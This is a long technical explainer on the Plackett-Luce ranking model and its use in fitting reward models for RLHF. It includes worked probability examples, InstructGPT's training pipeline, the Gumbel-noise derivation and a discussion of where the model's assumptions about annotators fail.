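# The Plackett-Luce model for learning rewards from rankings

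## From ordered answers to a reward function

The Plackett-Luce model assigns a hidden score to each option in a set and uses those scores to calculate the probability of every possible ranking. Machine-learning researchers mostly start from the rankings, which they collect from people or AI judges, and look for the scores that make those rankings most probable. The fitted scores then serve as a reward, which another system learns to increase.

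In a single query, a language model writes four answers, A, B, C and D, to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. An annotator ranks them from best to worst: C, A, D, B. The four answers are the offered set, its size is the list length K = 4, and the annotator's order is the ranking feedback. To train a language model on this judgement, an engineer needs a number for each answer, because the training algorithm makes an answer more or less likely according to its score. The ranking only gives the answers' order. It doesn't show how much better C is than A, and it gives no value to a fifth answer that the model writes later.

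### Why annotators order answers and don't score them

The obvious shortcut is to ask the annotator to mark each answer from 0 to 100, which requires no statistics. Sorting the answers by mark recovers their order, so the marks seem to contain at least as much information as a ranking.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to answer questions with numbers or to see the same questions in pairs and pick the item with the larger value. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. People who compared directly made fewer errors in all seven tasks. Their error rate for distances between cities was 17%, against 46% for people who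 gave numbers, and for the areas of circles it was 6% against 18%. They were also faster, with a median time of 144 seconds against 525 on a task about spelling mistakes.

The gaps were much smaller in the two tasks that most resemble judging a chatbot's answers. For advertising taglines, subjects had an error rate of 29% when they compared and 31% when they scored; for the relevance of image search results, the rates were 22% and 27%. Neither task has a correct answer, so "error" here means disagreement among the subjects. The experiments therefore support comparing strongly on questions of fact but more modestly on questions of taste. They also covered only pairs, not lists of four.

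One problem with scores is calibration. One annotator may give a 70 where another gives a 50, and the same annotator's scores may drift over an afternoon. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to runs that had earned comparable returns in the simulator. But robots that learned from these ratings did only slightly worse than robots that learned from simulated ratings, so noisy scores can still be useful.

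Comparisons also have a drawback, since each one yields a single bit. Shah and colleagues proved that, if the noise is Gaussian, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both designs as the data grow. Which design is better then depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes the same trade-off. Shah and colleagues advise first measuring both kinds of noise on a few questions with known answers. This is hard to do for chatbot replies, which often have no known correct answer.

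In practice the field has settled on relative judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported that people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often kept as extra information.

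### The reward model and its place in training

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Engineers usually build it from a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from a version of GPT-3 already trained to imitate good answers. They removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single score.

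That score belongs to a larger procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in InstructGPT had three steps:

1. Labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked several sampled answers to each prompt, and the researchers fitted the reward model to the rankings. This dataset had 33,000 prompts.
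3. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted from its starting point. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that optimizes a proxy hard enough ends up exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

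Before the procedure was applied to chatbots, Christiano and colleagues used an early form of it on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips of one or two seconds, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. The procedure is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, where a model learns to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for qualities that a program can't check, largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

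Researchers see only orderings, not true rewards, so they need a rule that connects orderings to hidden scores. The rule has to be probabilistic, rather than always ranking the higher score first, because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment with comparisons among four samples, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time.

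### Two options: the Bradley-Terry model

For two options the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo worked it out in 1929 for tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Each option i has a reward r(i), which can be any real number, and a weight w(i) = exp(r(i)), which is always positive. The probability that the annotator prefers i to j is i's share of the combined weight:

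P(i beats j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by w(i) gives the second. Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any real number z into a probability.

If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, annotators prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.731. This probability is 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.881 for a difference of 2 and 0.953 for a difference of 3. With a difference of 1, two annotators who choose independently pick the same answer only 61% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²). Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

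The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself and the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The scale is also relative, because the gap between two answers' rewards is measured against the noise in the annotator's choices. If annotators with the same tastes chose more erratically, the fitted rewards would be closer together. A high reward also doesn't mean an answer is good. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often just less incorrect than the others.

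To go from judgements back to rewards, suppose ten annotators compare A with B and seven prefer A. Write Δ for the unknown difference r(A) − r(B). If the annotators judge independently, a candidate value of Δ gives these particular ten judgements the probability

σ(Δ)⁷ × (1 − σ(Δ))³

With the data fixed and Δ free to vary, this expression is the likelihood of Δ. With thousands of judgements the product becomes a vanishingly small number, so in practice everyone works with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

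7 log σ(Δ) + 3 log(1 − σ(Δ))

The log-likelihood is −6.93 at Δ = 0, −6.13 at Δ = 1, and −7.27 at Δ = 2. It peaks at −6.11, where σ(Δ) equals the observed share of 0.7, so Δ = log(7/3), or about 0.85. This value of Δ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. The peak is rather flat, so ten judgements hardly separate 0.85 from 1.

A reward model has to do the same for a great many pairs at once, and with far fewer than ten judgements for each. All the pairs share one network, so a judgement about one pair also shifts the scores of others. For each comparison the training loss is

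−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where x is the prompt. Minimising the average of this loss over the dataset is the same as maximising the log-likelihood. If the network scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the chosen answer 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. A confident mistake costs far more, about 5 at a difference of 5 in the wrong direction.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of an upset approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but human annotators sometimes misclick or lose concentration even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps every predicted win probability at 0.95.

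### Linear rewards

A neural network with billions of adjustable weights is a poor object for theorems. Most of the theory about learning from rankings replaces it with a linear reward:

r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a)

Here x is the prompt and a is the answer. The known feature map φ describes each prompt-answer pair with a list of d numbers. The vector θ, also of length d, is unknown. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, let θ = (2, −1), and let the features be (0.8, 0.2) for answer A and (0.4, 0.4) for answer B. The rewards are 1.4 and 0.4, the difference is 1, and A wins with probability 0.731.

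The features φ can come from a person's list of good qualities, but according to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, they usually come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. φ is the internal state that remains, and θ is a new last layer on top of it, so the linear reward treats the last layer as the only part of the network that learns. Real reward models have this structure, but engineers train them differently. Zhu and colleagues note that the features in InstructGPT can keep changing while the reward model learns, and that they hold φ fixed to keep the analysis simple. A theorem about linear rewards therefore covers only fitting a last layer to frozen features, and extending it to a whole network requires a further argument.

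A linear reward leaves only d numbers to learn, however many prompts and answers there are, and a comparison between two answers also gives information about any other answer with overlapping features. The probability that a beats a′ becomes σ(θ·(φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′))), which is logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. The linear form also includes the older setting in which each of N items has its own free score. Each item's feature vector then has a 1 in that item's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and θ is the list of scores.

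Theorists usually also limit the lengths of the feature vectors and θ. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) uses typical limits of 1 for each feature vector and B for θ. Two such feature vectors are at most 2 apart, so no two rewards can differ by more than 2B. With B = 1, the favorite in the most lopsided comparison possible wins with probability 0.881. With B = 5, that probability is 0.99995, so the annotator's answer is almost certain.

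### What two options leave open

The annotator in the opening example ranked four answers rather than comparing two. She returned the order C, A, D, B, which is one of 24 possible orders. Maximum likelihood requires a probability for that order, and the probabilities of all 24 have to add up to 1.

Multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the six pairs in a list of four answers does not give the probability of the list's order, because it treats the pairs as independent. If the four answers are equally good, each pair has probability 1/2, so each order gets (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, and the 24 orders together get 24/64, or 0.375. The other 0.625 goes to combinations that contain a cycle, such as C over A, A over D and D over C, which no order can produce.

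Splitting a ranking into pairs gives a usable training loss, but the product of the pair probabilities is not the probability of the ranking, and the mismatch grows with the length of the list. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, because this yields comparisons faster, and then trained on every pair in each list. A list of nine answers has 36 pairs and 362,880 possible orders.

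A proper model for rankings must use the same hidden rewards as Bradley-Terry, assign probabilities that sum to 1 over all possible orders, and match Bradley-Terry when the list has only two options. The Plackett-Luce model meets these conditions by building the ranking from the top, one choice at a time from the remaining options.

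## How the model gives a probability to a ranking

The annotator in the sky example ranked four answers C, A, D, B. In the Plackett-Luce model she gets there by repeated choice. She picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, and the leftover answer comes last. At each step, the chance that she picks an answer is its share of the combined weight of the answers still available. The probability of her ranking is the product of these chances:

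w(C) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(D)) × w(D) / (w(B) + w(D))

For a list of any length K, write σ(1) for the option in first place, σ(2) for the option in second place, and so on. The Plackett-Luce formula is

P(σ) = ∏ₖ w(σ(k)) / (w(σ(k)) + w(σ(k+1)) + … + w(σ(K))), with k running from 1 to K

The last factor is always 1, since only one option remains. With K = 2, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The probabilities of all K! orders add up to 1, because the shares at every step add up to 1.

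Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, relays a physical picture of the same procedure. A vase holds an endless supply of colored balls, with one color per option and each color's share proportional to its option's weight. Someone draws balls one at a time and writes down each new color, ignoring repeats. The ranking is the order in which the colors first appear.

### An example with three options

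Let A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are e² = 7.389, e = 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. A comes first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. If A comes first, B and C compete for second place, and B wins with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The other five follow in the same way:

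| Ranking | Chance of the first pick | Chance of the second pick | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The order that matches the true rewards is the most likely one, but it turns up slightly less than half the time.

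### The same model as a race

The ranking can also come from a race instead of from choices. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) define the model this way in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. Each option i arrives at a random time T(i), drawn independently from an exponential distribution with rate w(i), and the order of arrival is the ranking. The chance that option i has not arrived by time t is exp(−w(i)t), and its average arrival time is 1/w(i). In the example, A takes 0.135 time units on average, B 0.368 and C 1.

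We can show that the race gives the same probabilities by starting with the winner. Option i wins at time t if it arrives then and all the others arrive later. The density for this is w(i) exp(−w(i)t) multiplied by exp(−w(j)t) for every other option j, which equals w(i) exp(−Wt), where W is the total weight of all the options. Integrating over t from 0 to infinity gives w(i)/W, the probability of choosing option i in the first step of repeated choice.

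The probabilities for the remaining places follow from the exponential distribution's lack of memory. If option j hasn't arrived by time t, the chance that it needs at least s more is exp(−w(j)(t+s)) / exp(−w(j)t) = exp(−w(j)s), the same as at the start. So after the first option arrives, the others are in a new race with the same rates. Option j arrives next with probability w(j) divided by the total weight of the options that remain. Repeating the argument for each place gives the Plackett-Luce formula one factor at a time.

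Dansie's (1988) doctoral thesis in statistics, *The Analysis of Permutations*, gets the same result by direct integration. For the order A, B, C, this means integrating first over C's arrival time, which must be later than B's, then over B's, which must be later than A's, and finally over A's. The three integrals produce the formula's factors in reverse order: 1, w(B)/(w(B) + w(C)) and w(A)/(w(A) + w(B) + w(C)).

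Taking logarithms turns the race into a statement about rewards. Define U(i) = −log T(i), so that an early arrival means a high U. The chance that U(i) is at most c is the chance that T(i) is at least exp(−c), which is

exp(−w(i) exp(−c)) = exp(−exp(−(c − r(i))))

This is the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, shifted by r(i). So U(i) is the reward plus a random Gumbel error, and the annotator ranks the options by these noisy rewards. Suppose the errors for A, B and C are −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3. The noisy rewards are then 1.6, 2.1 and 0.3, and the matching arrival times are 0.202, 0.122 and 0.741. Sorting by highest noisy reward or by earliest arrival gives the same order, B, A, C. A programmer can simulate an annotator by adding a separate Gumbel error to each reward and sorting the results from highest to lowest.

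The standard deviation of this error is about 1.28, so a reward difference of 1 is smaller than the typical noise in a single judgement.

### Why the noise has a Gumbel distribution

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, before the Plackett-Luce model existed, that people compare noisy impressions. He assumed that the noise was normally distributed. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its weight, however many options are offered.

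Yellott then asked whether any other noise would do the same, assuming that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Some other, rather unattractive distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly for pairs, but only the Gumbel distribution works once people also choose among three options. Data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly on pairs therefore don't establish that longer lists follow Plackett-Luce.

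Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that singles out Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If they were instead offered ten identical copies of each drink, it seems reasonable that their chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. It does in the race, because ten cups of coffee, each with rate w, produce their first arrival at rate 10w, and the rates for tea and milk also increase tenfold. Yellott proved that among noise models of Thurstone's type, only the Gumbel version has this property for every number of copies.

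Normal noise may give nearly the same probabilities as Gumbel noise. If the spread of the normal noise is set so that A beats B with probability 0.731, then A beats C with probability 0.891, compared with 0.881 under Gumbel noise. Marden conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions give approximately the same choice probabilities, though he admits that "reasonable" and "approximately" are vague. He recommends using the distribution that is easiest to work with, which he guesses is the Gumbel.

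### Part of a ranking follows the same model

A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so Bradley-Terry gives A a 0.731 chance of beating B. Plackett-Luce gives A the same chance of ranking above B when C is also in the list. In the three-option example, A ranks above B in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, and their probabilities of 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066 add up to 0.731.

In terms of weights, A comes first with probability w(A)/W, where W is the total for all three. Otherwise A can only beat B if C comes first and A comes second, which has probability w(C)/W × w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)). The sum is

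w(A)/W × (1 + w(C)/(w(A) + w(B))) = w(A)/W × W/(w(A) + w(B)) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B))

The race proves the general fact with almost no algebra. Take a Plackett-Luce ranking of an offered set S and cross out every option outside some smaller set S′. This leaves the options in S′ in their order of arrival. Their arrival times haven't changed, so they are still independent and exponential with the same rates, and their order is a Plackett-Luce ranking of S′ with the same weights. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves this without the race. He removes one option, adds up the probabilities of all the orders that differ only in where that option stood, and shows that the sum simplifies to the formula for the shorter list. Repeating this step removes any number of options.

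Not every plausible ranking model has this property. The product of pair probabilities doesn't add up to 1 over all rankings, but dividing it by its total fixes this. Marden attributes the resulting model to Colin Mallows, who suggested it in 1957. It describes an annotator who judges every pair independently and starts again whenever the judgements contain a cycle. With the same three rewards, this annotator puts A above B with probability 0.765 in a list of three, and with probability 0.731 when only A and B are on offer. The same reward difference would therefore give different probabilities in lists of different lengths.

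An item's Plackett-Luce weight means the same thing in every offered set, so an analyst can pool data from different sets. If the rankings are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the likelihoods of the individual lists, whatever their lengths, and the same weights appear in all of them. Under the model, InstructGPT's lists of different lengths could all inform one reward function. Hunter pooled the races of the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers competed in 36 races of 43 drivers each. Some drove in every race and some in only one. He excluded four drivers who came last in every race they entered, then fitted one score per driver to all the races together.

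Unlike an average finishing position, the fitted rewards take account of who else was racing. T. Stewart entered all 36 races and finished in position 12.61 on average. M. Bliss entered one race and came 14th, but has the higher fitted reward, 2.23 against 1.83. One race is weak evidence, and Bliss's reward has a standard error of 1.47, so this isn't a reason to call Bliss the better driver. Hunter takes such mismatches as a sign that much of the information about a driver comes from the strength of the opposition.

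The result for parts of rankings holds only if the analyst picks the subset without looking at the outcome. Keeping only the top two answers from each list breaks this condition. In the example, A and B are the top two in the lists ABC and BAC, and A leads in 0.486/(0.486 + 0.216), or 69%, of those lists. Treating these as ordinary comparisons would give a reward difference of 0.81 between A and B, when the true difference is 1.

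### When the annotator reports only the top of the list

Ranking all of a long list is tedious, and many systems collect only a favorite. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, define two shorter kinds of feedback: winner-only feedback, where the annotator reports the best option in the offered set, and top-m feedback, where she reports the best m options in order.

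Both likelihoods are the Plackett-Luce product, cut short. For winner-only feedback on an offered set S, the likelihood is its first factor:

P(i is best in S) = w(i) / (sum of w(j) over all j in S)

For top-m feedback it is the first m factors:

P(σ(1), …, σ(m)) = ∏ₖ w(σ(k)) / (sum of w(j) over the options in S not yet picked), with k running from 1 to m

Setting m = 1 covers feedback that names only the winner, and setting m = K − 1 gives the probability of the full ranking, because only one item is left for last place.

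In the sky example, suppose the annotator stops after naming C and A. Her report is compatible with two full rankings, (C, A, D, B) and (C, A, B, D), which have the same first two factors. Their third factors, w(D)/(w(B) + w(D)) and w(B)/(w(B) + w(D)), add up to 1, so adding the two probabilities leaves only the product of the first two factors. With more unranked options, all the later factors drop out in the same way.

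The unranked options B and D still appear in the denominators, because the annotator saw them and passed them over. In the three-option example, the probability that the top two are A and then B is 0.486, while the probability that A ranks somewhere above B is 0.731. An engineer who records "A, B" but omits that C was also offered will use the wrong likelihood.

If an annotator reports only that C is the worst of the three, the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of ABC and BAC, 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. No single factor in the formula has that value, so the product can't be shortened as it can when only the top items are reported. The number of rankings in the sum grows quickly with the length of the list.

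### What rankings can't reveal about the rewards

As with two options, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by exp(c), which cancels in each factor of the formula. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point. Hajek and colleagues make the rewards add up to 0, which turns the example's 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and −1. Saha and Gopalan set the largest weight to 1, which corresponds to rewards of 0, −1 and −2. In the NASCAR example, Hunter gave the driver A. Cameron a reward of 0 and measured the other drivers' rewards relative to that. Marden makes the weights add up to 1, so that each weight is the item's probability of coming first when all the items compete.

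For language models, the constant added to the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators rank answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to answers to other prompts, leaves every probability unchanged. The rankings therefore contain no direct evidence on whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another. A fitted reward model still scores both answers, but how their scores compare depends on how the model generalizes across prompts. With a linear reward, any feature that has the same value for all answers to a prompt, such as the prompt's length, cancels out, so the rankings give no information about its coefficient.

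The scale of the rewards raises a similar problem. Suppose the annotator's noise is s times as large, so that she ranks by r(i) + s × (Gumbel error). Dividing by s doesn't change the order, so she ranks as if the rewards were r(i)/s and the noise had its standard size. The weights become

w(i) = exp(r(i)/s)

Machine-learning researchers call s the temperature. The example's correct order A, B, C has probability 0.763 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.315 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature rises further, the probability of each of the six orders approaches 1/6.

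An analyst who sees only rankings can't separate the temperature from the rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 give every ranking the same probability as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 at temperature 10. The usual convention is to set the temperature s to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. Rankings can still determine ratios of reward differences, for instance that one item is as far above a second as the second is above a third. With a linear reward, halving the noise has the same effect on the data as doubling θ, so the norm bound B on θ also limits how consistent the annotators can be.

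### What Luce and Plackett contributed

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, was studying single choices. In 1959 he proposed an axiom about how the favorite in a large set relates to the favorite in a smaller one. Marden states it for an offered set T, a smaller set S inside T, and an option i in S:

P(i is best in T) = P(the best in T belongs to S) × P(i is best in S)

Marden illustrates this with soft drinks. The chance that someone's favorite among Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite is Coke equals the chance that the favorite is a cola times the chance that the person prefers Coke to Pepsi. In the three-option example, the best option is A or B with probability 0.910, and A beats B with probability 0.731. The product, 0.665, is A's chance of coming first.

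The axiom doesn't mention weights, but it implies them, as long as every option has some chance of beating every other. Let T be the set of all the items, and define w(i) as the probability that i is best in T. Dividing both sides of the axiom by the chance that the best item belongs to S gives

P(i is best in S) = w(i) / (sum of w(j) over all j in S)

This is the winner-only formula. Hunter reports that Luce proved that the axiom and the formula are equivalent. One consequence is independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

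An axiom about favorites needs a further assumption to give the probability of a ranking. Luce's separate Ranking Postulate adds the assumption that people rank by repeated choice. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that the axiom and the postulate together give the Plackett-Luce distribution.

In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), the statistician Robin Plackett constructed probability distributions over all the complete rankings of a set of objects and applied them to voting data, among other things. According to Marden, he presented the basic formula as a model of a horse race. A horse's weight is its chance of winning when all the horses run, and the chances for second place are the chances of winning if the race were run again without the winner. The formula for three items was already in print by then. Hunter credits it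 to Pendergrass and Bradley, who published in 1960, while Dansie credits it to Bradley and Terry.

Dansie describes Plackett's hierarchy of models, in which the Plackett-Luce formula is the first stage. For four items, the first stage has 3 free parameters, the second has 11, and the last has 23, enough to reproduce any distribution over the 24 orders. In the first stage, each pick removes an item from the list but doesn't change the weights of those that remain. In the second stage, weights belong to ordered pairs of items, so the chance that item 3 is ranked third depends on which item was ranked second.

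## What the model assumes about the person ranking

Keeping the weights fixed throughout a ranking means assuming that similar answers compete with each other no more than dissimilar ones, that a person's choices are equally noisy everywhere, and that all annotators share the same rewards. It's easy to construct cases where people violate each assumption. These violations matter in practice to the extent that they change the fitted rewards.

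### Near-copies

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between options i and j are the same in every offered set S that contains both:

P(i is best in S) / P(j is best in S) = w(i) / w(j)

Suppose an annotator finds answers A and B equally good and picks each half the time. The language model then produces B′, which differs from B by one synonym. B′ has the same weight as B, so the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the three answers a probability of 1/3. But if the annotator doesn't care about the synonym, she is still choosing between two things, so she picks A half the time and B and B′ a quarter of the time each. Her odds of picking A over B were 1 to 1 and are now 2 to 1.

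The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, a year after Luce published his axiom, and it became known as the red-bus/blue-bus example. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, people choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in color. The red bus takes half of the blue bus's share and nothing from the car's. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe the example as the best-known systematic violation of Luce's model in the empirical literature.

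Rodríguez's lecture notes state the problem in shares of travellers, which makes it easy to consider removing a bus instead of adding one. Suppose half the travellers take the train and a quarter take each bus. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 fit these shares exactly. If the city cancels the blue bus, the model predicts that the train's share rises to 2/3. This means that two thirds of the blue bus's passengers would switch to the train, even though the other bus is identical to the one they used to take.

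Even the direction of the error in the fitted rewards depends on what the annotator reports. Direct comparisons between A and B split evenly, so they give r(A) − r(B) = 0. If the annotator reports only the winner among A, B and B′, the fitted difference is log 2, or 0.69 in A's favor. If the annotator gives complete rankings and always keeps B and B′ next to each other, A is first half the time and last half the time. No Plackett-Luce weights can produce that pattern, and the maximum likelihood fit puts A 0.25 below B.

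Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, three equally good options each win a third of the time by symmetry, whatever that distribution is. The errors have to be correlated, so that a mood which favors B also favors B′. Let the errors be normal with equal variances, with correlation ρ between B's and B′'s and none with A's. With equal rewards, A then comes first with probability

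1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

This is 1/3 at ρ = 0, 0.428 at ρ = 0.8 and 1/2 at ρ = 1. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a fix of this kind. They granted that the standard model was computationally simple but thought its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". The fix needs more parameters, since nine answers have 36 pairwise correlations, and it is harder to compute, since the probability of a ranking becomes an integral with no closed form.

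A slightly *better* copy of an answer causes problems even when people only compare pairs. Let B″ be answer B with a typo corrected. People who see both will nearly always choose B″, say 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. If B ties with A, the model must then predict that B″ also beats A 95% of the time, although one typo hardly matters between two quite different answers. This prediction follows from strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x beats z at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of observed choices that violate this property but satisfy moderate transitivity, which only requires a rate at least as high as the lower of the two. The paper's model for such choices lets pairs differ in how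 easy they are to tell apart.

The independence assumption is still worth keeping because it lets an analyst pool lists of different answers and lengths. If an answer's appeal depended on the other answers in the list, there would be no single reward for the training algorithm to use. An engineer can delete obvious duplicates before the annotator sees them, but the remaining answers may still be similar, because answers from one language model tend to share facts, structure and mistakes to varying degrees.

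Violations of this assumption are also hard to detect in a small dataset. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, suppose 100 people choose from {A, C} and another 100 choose from {A, B, C}. The model predicts that only about 12 people in the first group and 9 in the second will pick C. With counts this small, the odds of A against C would have to differ between the groups by a factor of about 2.5 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Luce concluded that a reliable test of his axiom would need very large samples.

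### Picking the best or discarding the worst

The Plackett-Luce formula builds a ranking from the top, but an annotator could instead discard the worst answer, then the worst of what remains, and so on. The same mathematics describes this process if each answer has a weight for how bad it is and the chance of discarding an answer is proportional to its weight. The two models give different probabilities to full rankings, even when they give each answer the same chance of coming last.

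In the three-option example, C comes last with probability 0.7019, B with probability 0.2447 and A with probability 0.0534. If C is last, the order is either A, B, C or B, A, C, and B is second to last with probability 0.486/0.702 = 0.693. But a worst-first model with the same three last-place probabilities as its weights discards B after C with probability 0.2447/(0.2447 + 0.0534) = 0.821.

The Plackett-Luce model isn't reversible. If an analyst reverses every ranking, fits the model and then flips the signs of the rewards, the results will generally differ from the rewards fitted to the original rankings. They match when each ranking has only two options, because the model then reduces to Bradley-Terry, which treats winning and losing symmetrically.

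The asymmetry comes from the Gumbel noise, which has a longer right tail. Large errors in an answer's favor are more common than equally large errors against it, so a bad answer is more easily ranked first than a good one is ranked last. In the example, the worst answer comes first with probability 0.090, while the best comes last with probability 0.053. Normal noise would make these two probabilities equal, since the three rewards are evenly spaced.

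In the race version of the model, the annotator forms one noisy impression of each answer and sorts the answers by those impressions. The ranking is the same whether she sorts from the top, the bottom or the middle. The assumption is therefore weaker than the formula suggests, because it concerns the shape of the noise and requires her to work from the top only if she forms a fresh impression at each step. With complete rankings, an analyst who doubts the assumption can fit the model from best to worst and from worst to best, then compare the likelihoods.

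### Constant noise and no ties

Every factor in the formula uses the same rewards at the same temperature. But an annotator might choose her favorite carefully and then rush. If her second pick has a temperature of 2, then after choosing A she picks B over C with probability 0.622, instead of the model's 0.731. Later choices could also plausibly be more consistent than the first, since a list may contain one terrible answer that everyone ranks last.

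Complete rankings let us check the model, because first picks and second picks each give an estimate of the rewards. If the model were right, the two estimates would differ only by sampling error. In this case, the first picks put B ahead of C by 1, but the second picks put B ahead by only 0.5. A fit to the whole ranking gives an estimate between the two, so it understates the differences found in the careful first picks.

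One repair is to treat the data as top-m feedback, which discards the judgements after the first m picks. The other is to give each step its own temperature, which adds K − 2 parameters for lists of length K if the first temperature is fixed at 1. The probability that one item ranks above another can then depend on which other items are in the list. For example, with a second-pick temperature of 2, A ranks above B with probability 0.721 in the list of three and 0.731 when they are the only two items.

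Differences in noise between *prompts* are harder to detect. Rankings depend only on the rewards divided by the temperature, so a true difference of 3 on a prompt judged at temperature 3 looks the same as a difference of 1 on a prompt judged at temperature 1. A flexible reward model will assign both a difference of 1. Its output then mixes how much better an answer is with how easily people can tell, and a training algorithm that adds up rewards across prompts will give too little weight to important but difficult judgements. A linear reward is less able to adjust in this way because it uses the same θ for every prompt.

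Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, point out that ties have probability zero under any continuous noise. Annotators do find answers equally good, though, so an analyst has to decide what to do with those judgements.

Suppose a person declares a tie whenever her noisy impressions of two answers are less than δ apart. If the answers' rewards differ by Δ, she prefers the first with probability σ(Δ − δ), prefers the second with probability σ(−Δ − δ), and otherwise declares a tie. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.622, 0.182 and 0.195. Deleting the ties and fitting Bradley-Terry to the rest gives an estimated difference of 1.23. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer takes no more effort and gives 0.94, which is much closer to the true value of 1.

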